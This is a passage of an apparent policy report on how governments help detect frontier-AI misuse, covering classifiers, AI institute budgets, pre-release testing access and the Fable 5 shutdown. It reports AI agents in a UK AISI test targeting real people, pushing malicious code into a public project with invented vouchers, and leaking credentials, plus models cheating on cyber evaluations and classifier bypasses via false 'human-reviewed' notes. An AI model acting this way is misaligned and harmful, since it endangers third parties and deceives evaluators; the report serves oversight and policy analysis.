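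The order didn't switch off the classifier, because Anthropic runs it and can keep using the list of indicators it already has. But that list may need updating as models improve, and only the NNSA can decide what else to release. Relations have since recovered somewhat. Poulson, in *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, reports that the government restored Anthropic's status as a federal contractor on 12 June and that the Federal Communications Commission restarted a small trial of Claude in July. According to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, one court permanently blocked a key designation of the company as a security risk, while an appeals court upheld another. These developments don't show whether the NNSA still works on the classifier. The dispute that put the partnership in doubt was about autonomous weapons and surveillance, not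 how well the two sides were detecting nuclear misuse.

A government list would help more with some other kinds of misuse than with others. Developers can find plenty of cyberattacks in their own logs, and Anthropic has already used banned accounts to extend its cyber probes. Biology and chemistry are more like the nuclear case, because governments closely guard some of the relevant information. In August 2025, Anthropic described its work with the NNSA as a model that others could replicate in other national security domains, which suggests it had no finished biological or chemical counterpart to announce then. It is unclear whether one exists now.

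Governments also help by attacking classifiers that companies have already built. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes such work by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models, and its US counterpart in the Commerce Department, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. The testers found that false notes in the text, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed it, completely bypassed some of Anthropic's early classifiers. Anthropic then fixed the flaw. A score of 94.8% on straightforward prompts wouldn't have revealed this kind of weakness.

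### Detectors that governments run themselves

It is much harder to establish whether any government trains or runs its own detector. The United States has some of what it would need. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with AWS, for secret and restricted data. An agency could in principle run a detector there and train it on indicators too sensitive to give to a company. But the cloud's announced purpose is to support the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme for using AI in scientific discovery, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

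The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and cyber operations, also works closely with a developer. Poulson relays a Financial Times report that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyberattacks, and that about half a dozen Anthropic employees were working inside the agency, partly to customise models for particular jobs. Customising a model is a step towards training one, but the report describes the NSA as a user of Mythos and doesn't suggest that the agency watches what other users do with it.

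UK AISI has the skills to build a detector, judging by its success in breaking Anthropic's. In the work described above, though, its role was to attack classifiers that Anthropic ran.

Secrecy makes any inventory of this kind unreliable. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that the White House was working with AI companies on secret safety measures, which might or might not include a detector. An intelligence agency that had one would probably not announce it. It is also unclear whether authorities in the EU, Singapore, Japan or China run models to detect misuse of frontier AI, and their silence would be weak evidence either way.

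### What each approach would cost and add

Supplying knowledge seems to take the fewest government resources of the three approaches. The NNSA contributed about a year of specialists' time, some secure computing and the work of deciding what it could safely share. Anthropic did the rest, using a description of dangerous conversations that it would have struggled to write alone.

This approach works only where the government knows more than the company and the company wants the help. The list also covers less than the NNSA knows, because the agency had to leave out whatever it couldn't share.

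A government detector could use that remaining knowledge, and might detect more if several developers sent it their traffic. The Chinese-linked espionage group that switched between Claude, Gemini and Codex would have looked more suspicious to someone who could see all three sets of requests. But the government would need a live feed of prompts from each company, which raises obvious privacy objections, and enough computing power to check them all. The proponents of stronger monitoring guessed that checking everything with a smaller model would add about 10% to a service's computing cost, and here the public would pay that for every participating developer.

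The government would also have to deal with the false alarms. In the worst case above, officials would receive 37,000 innocent people's conversations for every nine or ten real cases. They could ask developers to send only the conversations that the developers' own filters had flagged. That would greatly reduce the volume, but the government detector could then never find anything those filters had missed.

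A detector that uses classified indicators can also reveal them. When it blocks a conversation, the user learns that the government considers something in that conversation sensitive. A patient user could submit many slightly different prompts and work out which detail triggers the block. Officials could prevent this by flagging conversations silently, but then the user would still get an answer, so the detector would help investigators without preventing misuse.

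A national model would be the most expensive option and the least useful for detection. The government would need to gather training data, hire scarce staff and buy enough computing power to keep up with companies that spend far more than it does. The NNSA was a leading customer for high-performance computing for three decades, but its head, Brandon Williams, told an audience in June 2026 that with AI the "U.S. government can no longer set the pace". In his view, a procurement cycle of five to seven years would leave the agency behind, which is why it uses commercial cloud services.

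A government with its own model wouldn't depend on a supplier that might refuse certain uses, as Anthropic did in February. The staff who built the model might also get better at testing private models or writing indicator lists, though the NNSA wrote a useful list without first training a frontier model.

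## The money and staff of government AI institutes

The NNSA's list of nuclear indicators was a one-time job for specialists who already worked for the government, but testing every important new model for how it could help a hacker or a poisoner requires a permanent staff. The US has CAISI for this, and Britain has UK AISI. Neither institute reads what the public types into chatbots, so their budgets go mostly to finding out how models could be misused and hardly at all to catching people who misuse them.

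### What the two institutes have

CAISI gets $10 million a year. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story on ABC News (8 November 2026), says that is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which puts UK AISI near $80 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July, says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer counts CAISI's funding as about $15 million, which puts UK AISI at a little under $90 million.

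UK AISI also grew quickly. In June 2023, the British science department had one AI researcher. By May 2024, AISI had over 30 technical researchers, and it now says it has more than 100 technical staff.

The EU has an AI Office, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India and China have institutes or networks of their own. Ranking them all by budget would be misleading because they do different jobs. The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act, which takes lawyers as well as testers. India and China built theirs largely out of existing research institutions, which pay part of the cost from their own budgets. The table covers only the American and British institutes, so it doesn't show whether some other government does more.

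| | CAISSI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million (November 2026) | Roughly $80–90 million, from press comparisons (July and November 2026) |
| Staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's (July 2026) | Over 100 technical staff (undated) |
| Place in government | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| Main work | Testing American and foreign models, writing evaluations and standards, informing other agencies | Research on what advanced AI can do, and on safeguards against its risks |
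| Power to compel companies | None | None |

### Ten, fifteen or twenty-seven million dollars

People quote three different figures for CAISSI's budget, and each is correct for what it counts.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress appropriated $10 million for the centre in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. (A US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the year before.) The 2026 figure is a ceiling, because the spending deal described in MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* set aside $55 million for NIST's AI research, including "up to" $10 million for the centre.

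The $15 million includes part of a loan. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government, lent the centre $10 million spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, and Transformer both add half of that, $5 million, to the centre's 2026 appropriation. The loan period ended on 30 September 2026, so unless another source has replaced it, CAISSI started the new fiscal year with a third less money than before. The centre may also have to pay the loan back. At a June session on a bill about the centre, a member of the House Science Committee offered an amendment on "reimbursement of loans", then withdrew it.

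The administration requested the $27 million for fiscal 2027. The request combines an $11 million base with $16 million for expansion, to pay for rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and studies of AI progress in the US and abroad. IFP notes that officials prepared it before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two models whose hacking abilities surprised much of the government.

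Congress hasn't granted it. When the fiscal year began on 1 October, Congress had passed none of its regular spending bills for 2027. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request*, citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that a stopgap law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels. If CAISSI is funded the same way, it will have about $2 million for those ten weeks. In mid-November, Neenan (2026) wrote in *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* that Congress might need another stopgap. That would presumably continue funding at the same rate.

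The bills in progress don't settle the matter either. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its 2027 funding bills on 12 November. The summary of its science bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISSI. A summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats lists $725 million for NIST's research programmes, excluding local projects that members requested. The 2026 deal gave NIST about $1.8 billion, including about $1.25 billion for research. These totals may not count the same things, but they don't suggest that NIST will have much new money to pass on. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a separate bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

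The administration might be able to raise the centre's budget from $10 million to $27 million without Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion and that NIST's leaders can move about 70% of it. The extra $17 million would be roughly 2% of the money they can move. But the 2026 deal stops agencies from cutting any programme's funding by more than 5% without congressional approval, so NIST would have to spread the cuts across programmes. Congress may also have meant "up to $10 million" as a limit. Still, the administration asked for $27 million, and it could probably have found some of the difference if it had made the centre a priority.

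### What $84 million would buy

IFP estimated the cost of each task that the administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given the centre. It calculated that a "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year, and an "equipped" one that could do all of the tasks would cost $84 million.

The limited centre would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On its lower budget, it would do little to set up a planned information-sharing centre where banks, utilities and similar firms would report AI-enabled attacks and receive warnings. The equipped centre would help set up the information-sharing centre and analyse the reports. Of everything on IFP's list, this work comes closest to watching for actual misuse.

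The equipped budget has four parts:

| Work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Tracking AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |

These add up to $52 million. Managers, support staff, computing, contracts and overheads make up the rest.

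Nearly all of the estimate depends on the number of people and what they cost. IFP gives every employee a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $351,000 per person. It then adds 10% for overheads. On top of that subtotal, it adds 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. If *P* is the cost of all the staff, the total is

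1.1 × 1.18 × *P* ≈ 1.3*P*

so each employee adds about $456,000 to the budget. That makes it possible to translate the various budgets into people:

| Annual budget | Approximate staff |
|---|---|
| $10 million (the appropriation) | 22 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 33 |
| $26 million (limited centre) | 57 |
| $27 million (the 2027 request) | 59 |
| $84 million (equipped centre) | 184 |

Transformer reported that UK AISI has over 100 technical staff and that CAISI has less than a third as many people. The $15 million row fits these figures only roughly, because UK AISI also employs non-technical staff.

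The total is a little harder to reproduce. The four parts would pay for about 148 people. IFP says it assumed six to ten technical staff for each support worker, which adds 15 to 25 people and brings the sum to $74–79 million. Leadership posts may account for the remaining $5–10 million, which is a small discrepancy for an estimate of this kind.

The salary assumption matters more. IFP acknowledges that a flat rate overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. If a quarter of the 184 employees had to be paid double, the staff bill would rise by 25%. The other costs are percentages of that bill, so the whole budget would rise by the same proportion, to $105 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the bill about the centre, told a hearing covered by FedScoop that he thought the centre would eventually need a similar amount, $100 million a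 year.

IFP also assumes that tests, once built, can run "for many years" before needing major updates, so the staff who build them can later move to other work. UK AISI's experience makes this doubtful, at least for hacking, where building new tests looks more like a permanent expense. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. Once the best models can complete a test, it no longer shows how much better the next model is. In July, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so staff also have to check how a model got its score.

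The cost model may also underestimate computing costs. At 8%, the equipped centre would have about $5.7 million a year for computing, or $190,000 per model if it tested thirty AI models. UK AISI has found that models achieve more when testers raise the usual limits on computation, and a determined attacker wouldn't observe those limits. But companies may let a government tester use their models for free, which would allow much more testing on the same budget.

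Everything on IFP's list would probably cost more than $84 million, though not many times more. The $850 million figure is weaker. IFP says the US would spend this much if its centre received the same share of government spending as Britain's does. The British institute gets $80–90 million, so the figure would be right only if the US government spent about ten times as much as the British government. Federal spending is around $7 trillion a year and British public spending is somewhere near $1.8 trillion, so the ratio is closer to four and the equivalent US budget would be roughly $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending.

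Either way, the comparison isn't a good guide to what CAISSI needs, because testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

### Whether pay is the real obstacle

More money may not help if the centre can't hire the people it wants. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House Science Committee in July that recruiting for government is hard in general, and harder for experts in testing AI, who can easily earn more at a private company. He wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty", limited periods of public service between other jobs.

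Some evidence suggests that hiring is a separate problem from the budget. In June, Obernolte offered one amendment to raise the centre's authorised funding to $100 million and another to let it hire enough technical experts for its mission. He withdrew both, but he evidently didn't think more funding alone would solve the hiring problem. IFP thinks the centre would have to pay senior researchers more than the ordinary scale permits. It points to special NIST pay authorities and to posts outside the normal hiring system, so there are legal ways around the cap, at least for some posts.

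Hiring has a political obstacle too. People who know how to test frontier models have often worked at the companies that build them. In April the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job after four days, and Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. An expert considering a temporary government job might reasonably worry about losing it for similar reasons, and a higher salary wouldn't do much to reassure them.

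UK AISI, however, has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It credits a "unique structure within the government" that lets it work like a startup, but it also offers recruits substantial funding, computing and early access to models, so it is unclear whether flexible rules or money mattered more. CAISI has also attracted such people, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models and now heads AI safety at the centre.

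At CAISSI's present size, the budget seems to be the tighter limit. On IFP's assumptions, $10 million pays for about 22 people, and the US government should be able to find that many. If the budget rose to $84 million, the centre would have to find another 160 or so, and pay and hiring rules could easily leave posts empty. The number of unfilled posts now would help to show whether the centre mainly needs money, since many vacancies would mean that the pay rules already matter.

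A government can also have companies do some of its testing work. In October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for public and private customers, published the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the benchmark, DualChem, as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have harmless or dangerous uses. The government chose the subject, and Scale supplied much of the expertise and tested about 30 frontier models. The best models answered about 67% of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, and they didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

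This is useful to an institute with few chemists, but the partnership began in February 2025 and took about twenty months to produce one benchmark in one field. Scale says it could repeat the work in any area the government cares about. The government would still need enough staff of its own to judge whether the tests were good, particularly if their maker also works for companies whose models are being tested.

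### Which new models a government tested

One way to judge whether the institutes have enough capacity is to look at the main models released between June and October 2026. When developers release a model, they usually publish a "system card" that describes the model's abilities, its risks and sometimes what outside testers found. The institutes also publish their own reports.

| Model | Government testers | Published findings |
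|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | UK AISI, and apparently CAISSI | UK AISI's, in Anthropic's system card |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | UK AISI's, in OpenAI's system card |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISSI together | A joint report on hacking ability |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | UK AISI's report on simulated attacks |
| Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 4 Argon | Unclear | No report on UK AISI's list to 26 October |

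Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, and none from CAISSI. CAISSI was probably still testing frontier models, as Transformer's sources said, and it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced the model offline. The companies write the cards, so they may have left out what CAISSI told them. The blank cells in the bottom row don't prove that nobody tested those models either, because an institute can give its results to the developer privately.

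Public reporting has narrowed, though. In the spring UK AISI published separate reports on the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its list has no such report for Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. Its Astra report instead covers how often the model attacks, without being asked, software that other people rely on. That matters for controlling agents, but it doesn't show how much Astra would help Colin, the intruder imagined earlier, if he asked.

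Governments' clearest published finding on hacking is about Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that they could test without anybody's permission. In July, the two institutes concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

### CAISSI's director and its reports

The administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June, but the joint report on Kimi K3 still appeared on UK AISI's website in July. Perhaps the halt didn't cover joint work, or officials minded less about a report that found a Chinese model behind American ones. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

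The centre has also lacked stable leadership. Chris Fall, who succeeded Burns as director, resigned after a few months. It has had no permanent director since then, and the head of NIST is filling in. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with three companies, without explanation.

The Associated Press then reported in November that officials had asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

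Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. That worry is harder to dismiss now that the centre has stopped publishing its assessments. If only officials and the companies see the findings, outside experts can't compare them with their own tests and notice if the conclusions become suspiciously mild.

Others think that being closer to President Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible, since staff who report to the White House might at least be listened to. Transformer describes how officials and business leaders fought over whether to block Mythos and Fable, while CAISI's technical findings seem to have had little effect.

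The part about money is less convincing. The White House had already asked for $27 million, and Kratsios had told Congress that the centre could use more. The main delay is in Congress, which hasn't passed a regular budget for anyone. Closeness could still help if it led to a larger request for fiscal 2028 or to Commerce moving money it already controls. Neither would require the centre to stop publishing.

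### The British institute's own incident

UK AISI has more money and staff than CAISSI, but it still lost control of a test in July 2026. The incident is evidence of how well a government tester watches its own systems, though, like the attack on Hugging Face, it wasn't misuse.

The institute was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that the institute ran one challenge 122 times, on seven models, between 25 and 28 July. It gave the agents live internet access so they could look for tools as a real attacker would, and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, an agent targeted real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

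In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to vouch for the change and pressured the volunteer who maintained the project. A human reviewer spotted the code and rejected it. Agents also sent files to real people to try to get them to run the files. One agent left login details on a public site, and agents in later runs found and used them.

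According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour of noticing it. The runs had started three days earlier, so some of the activity could have gone unnoticed for much longer than an hour. An agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, finally raised the alarm. Similar activity over an ordinary connection might not have set it off.

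This compares well with OpenAI, which took nine days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, although UK AISI had far fewer agents to watch. UK AISI also disclosed the incident, with a technical report, a week after discovering it.

The institute stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised that, before resuming them, it would restrict internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they ran, and reconsider the design of the tests and their environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made these changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its work. The promise to monitor evaluations as they ran suggests that nobody was following the July runs closely, even though the institute tests how well companies monitor their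 models.

The repair took about two months and occupied several of the institute's teams. A budget of $10 million would pay for a centre of 22 people, which is too few to spare several teams. IFP's list of tasks also has no separate item for keeping the tests secure. The timing of the repair was bad too, because in August and September the institute that still published its findings had paused its riskiest hacking tests and the other was publishing nothing.

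## How governments get access to closed models

A government institute can't test a closed model unless the developer provides access. UK AISI and its American counterpart can't compel companies to provide it, so they depend on voluntary agreements. The European Commission has had the legal power to demand access since 2 August 2026.

### What a tester needs

Testers want a model early enough for the developer to fix the problems they find, but an early version may behave differently from the one the public gets. The White House seems more concerned about that difference. In August, its officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

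Testers also need a version with reduced safeguards. If a model refuses to write attack code, they can't tell whether it is able to. If it is, someone who later gets past the refusals could use it to write that code. CAISI said in May that developers frequently provided such versions (Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*). UK AISI appears to get them too, since it ran Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual classifiers in its July tests. Testers also need the finished product to test the safeguards themselves.

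The US government can now have access to the most capable closed models for up to 30 days, if their developers agree. A May draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but not to design new ones for an unexpected ability. Testers also need computing power, which the order doesn't provide, so they have to fund it themselves or rely on the developer to offer it.

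Governments get very few records of how people really use a model. Avcıoğlu (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, xAI to give US early access to AI models* that CAISI's agreements cover assessments after release. These could show whether a model's safeguards still hold six months later, but testers send their own prompts and don't see anyone else's.

If CAISI had tested the model behind Colin's coding assistant, it might know exactly how well the model writes an exploit for payroll software. But it would not know that Colin had asked for one unless it had OpenAI's logs or a report from the company.

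### The American agreements and the June order

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones, and the two older agreements changed to match the administration's priorities. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

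Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now took part. That is true only if Meta is not counted as one, because Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that on 24 June the White House was still pressing Meta to sign. Tom's Hardware also points out that the centre has no permanent legal standing, so a company can withdraw from its agreement and an administration can close the centre.

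On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that created a second route. Under it, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a secret benchmark of models' hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its unreleased model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the two sides choose together. The order rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

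The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company planned to give partners a model on 1 March and everyone else on 1 April, officials could start testing on 30 January, two months before the public release.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was ordinary at breaking into computers wouldn't qualify under the order. The detailed framework that officials wrote to carry out the order may be broader. Axios' sources said it defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. One person told Axios in September that the definition in effect relied on companies already knowing what the government meant.

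Outsiders can't check, because the framework is secret. Officials finished it by the August deadline and showed it to selected companies, whose representatives couldn't photograph it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that the most important technology in the world can't have "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). A White House official defended the secrecy in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that unclassified material isn't necessarily something to "broadcast". Hiding the benchmark's questions makes sense, because developers could otherwise train models to do well or badly on them. It's harder to see what an attacker would gain from knowing which office reviews a model or how long the review takes.

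The framework reportedly also calls for detailed logs of who uses a model during the government's review. These would help catch an insider who stole the model or used it for an attack, but the logging stops before the model is released to the public.

### Who does what in Washington

A companion memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), followed on 5 June. Most of it concerns how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI. It also gave the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' models from theft and copying. The partners may share threat intelligence and work together to find weaknesses in models by attacking them. If the NSA were following a hacking group, it could use such a partnership to warn Anthropic about the group,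 though the memorandum doesn't require this.

In June, the main responsibilities under the two documents and existing law looked like this:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| NSA | Decides which models are "covered"; helps to build the benchmark and the access framework; forms security partnerships with developers |
| Treasury | Helps to build the benchmark and framework; leads a clearinghouse for software flaws |
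| CISA | Helps to build the benchmark and framework; defends civilian government networks |
| CAISI and its parent, NIST | CAISI tests models under its own agreements; officials consult NIST on the benchmark and framework |
| Energy Department | Develops AI for national security work and helps to plan secure computing |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Enforces export controls; has no task under either document |
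| Justice Department | Gives priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers |

CAISI was in an awkward position because it already had agreements with the developers, but the memorandum isn't addressed to the Commerce Department, which houses it. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from an organisation that places technical specialists in government, reports speculation that some evaluation work was moving from CAISI to agencies such as the NSA. OpenAI and others wanted a civilian agency to keep that work. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored a bill that would put oversight under civilian leadership (Fortune (2026)).

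The NSA has one of the government's strongest hacking teams and knows how foreign groups operate. But it reportedly uses Mythos for its own cyberattacks, so it might prefer not to disclose an ability it finds useful. CISA is a civilian agency, but Horizon reports that it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

No agency in the table has the job of finding out how people misuse models after release. The Justice Department gets involved once there is a crime to investigate, and the Treasury's clearinghouse collects software flaws, not suspicious prompts. Axios reported in September that the framework had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, writes in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) that companies and intelligence agencies have no standing classified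 channel for sharing what they know about dangerous users. For biological threats, they also lack the looser arrangements that exist for hacking.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration blocked two models by a method that the order didn't mention.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It offered Mythos 5, a version without the strict biological and cyber safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*). Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a way to make Fable do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked.

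At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under export-control law to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone that evening, including American companies that were using them to find and fix their own flaws.

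The government has said little publicly about why it imposed the controls. An unnamed White House official told Politico that they were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune (2026)). The government was apparently worried that someone who got past Fable's safeguards could use it for cyberattacks.

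Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter contained no details of the threat and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a bypass. As Anthropic understood it, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, which had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and that recalling models for a failure this narrow would stop nearly all new releases.

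Anthropic also said that it had worked with the US government and UK AISI, among others, to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. None of the testers had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. They hadn't ruled out narrower bypasses, and Anthropic expected people to find some. It was relying on monitoring to catch whoever used them, so it had started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days.

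The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some users a few days before the end of June, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, with the government's help, to block the reported technique. It had also found that at least eight other models could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7 (Anthropic, 2026).

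On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument. If a Chinese model can do the same thing, keeping Fable from foreigners denied them very little. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. But Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of its own product, and officials may have had evidence they didn't share. They may also have feared that the same trick would work for something worse than minor flaws, which a test on minor flaws can't rule out.

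The procedure is easier to criticise. The power to restrict models lay with BIS, which had no particular expertise in testing them, rather than with CAISI, which had experience of doing so. Anthropic didn't know what level of danger would justify a recall, so it couldn't show that Fable was below that level. It also had no obvious way to appeal. The company says it supports a legal power to block unsafe models under clear rules. Those rules would have to let the government act before a hearing, because a bypass that really did enable serious attacks would need a quick response.

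The Atlantic Council proposes requiring written evidence within two days and ending emergency orders automatically after thirty days. The evidence requirement would have helped in this case, but the thirty-day limit would not have mattered because the shutdown lasted only nineteen days.

According to Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity, and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. Reports of malicious activity could give the government information that no amount of testing would. But this commitment came out of private negotiations with one company, and the public doesn't know what counts as malicious or how quickly Anthropic has to report it.

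### Whether "voluntary" still means voluntary

OpenAI, the next company to release a major model, gave GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default (RANE (2026)). The administration cleared a broad launch in early July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now in effect licenses frontier models. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order doesn't cite any statute that would let the government require a review.

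Both views can be true. The order can't force OpenAI to hand over a model, but OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's product off the market, so it had good reason to cooperate anyway.

That pressure probably gets governments more models to test, but it could also make developers less candid. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to a ban. A developer could still provide the model on time without disclosing a weakness its own staff had noticed, and a small team with 30 days to test might well miss it.

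### Britain's lost and recovered access

UK AISI gets models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In September, the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them.

It is unclear how much access Britain lost. The strongest evidence concerns one model, Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reports that UK AISI published a letter in September saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. Infosecurity Magazine states as fact that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the US, but British ministers never confirmed a wider loss.

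The restriction also seems to have come after the June settlement, which limited Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. But UK AISI was running that model in late July, so British testers presumably had an exception, or the terms had loosened. Mythos 5.1 apparently had no such exception in September.

On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others, so it isn't clear whether they included Mythos 5.1. Asked about Britain's access, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

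He has reason to be cautious, because Britain's agreements are with companies, and a company can't honour one if its own government forbids it. It was also unclear whether the secret American framework allows developers to share models with foreign governments. If UK AISI can't obtain a model, its larger budget won't help it test that model.

Britain can offer developers good testing in return for access. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities that developers then fixed. Most countries without a frontier developer have no institute of that quality and would find it harder to ask for access. Germany announced its own institute on 8 June. Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, thinks such institutes are the best way for European governments to build lasting relationships with American developers. He suggests that the developers could eventually install their models on isolated computers inside each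 country, much as Britain controls its own nuclear weapons but depends on the US to maintain them.

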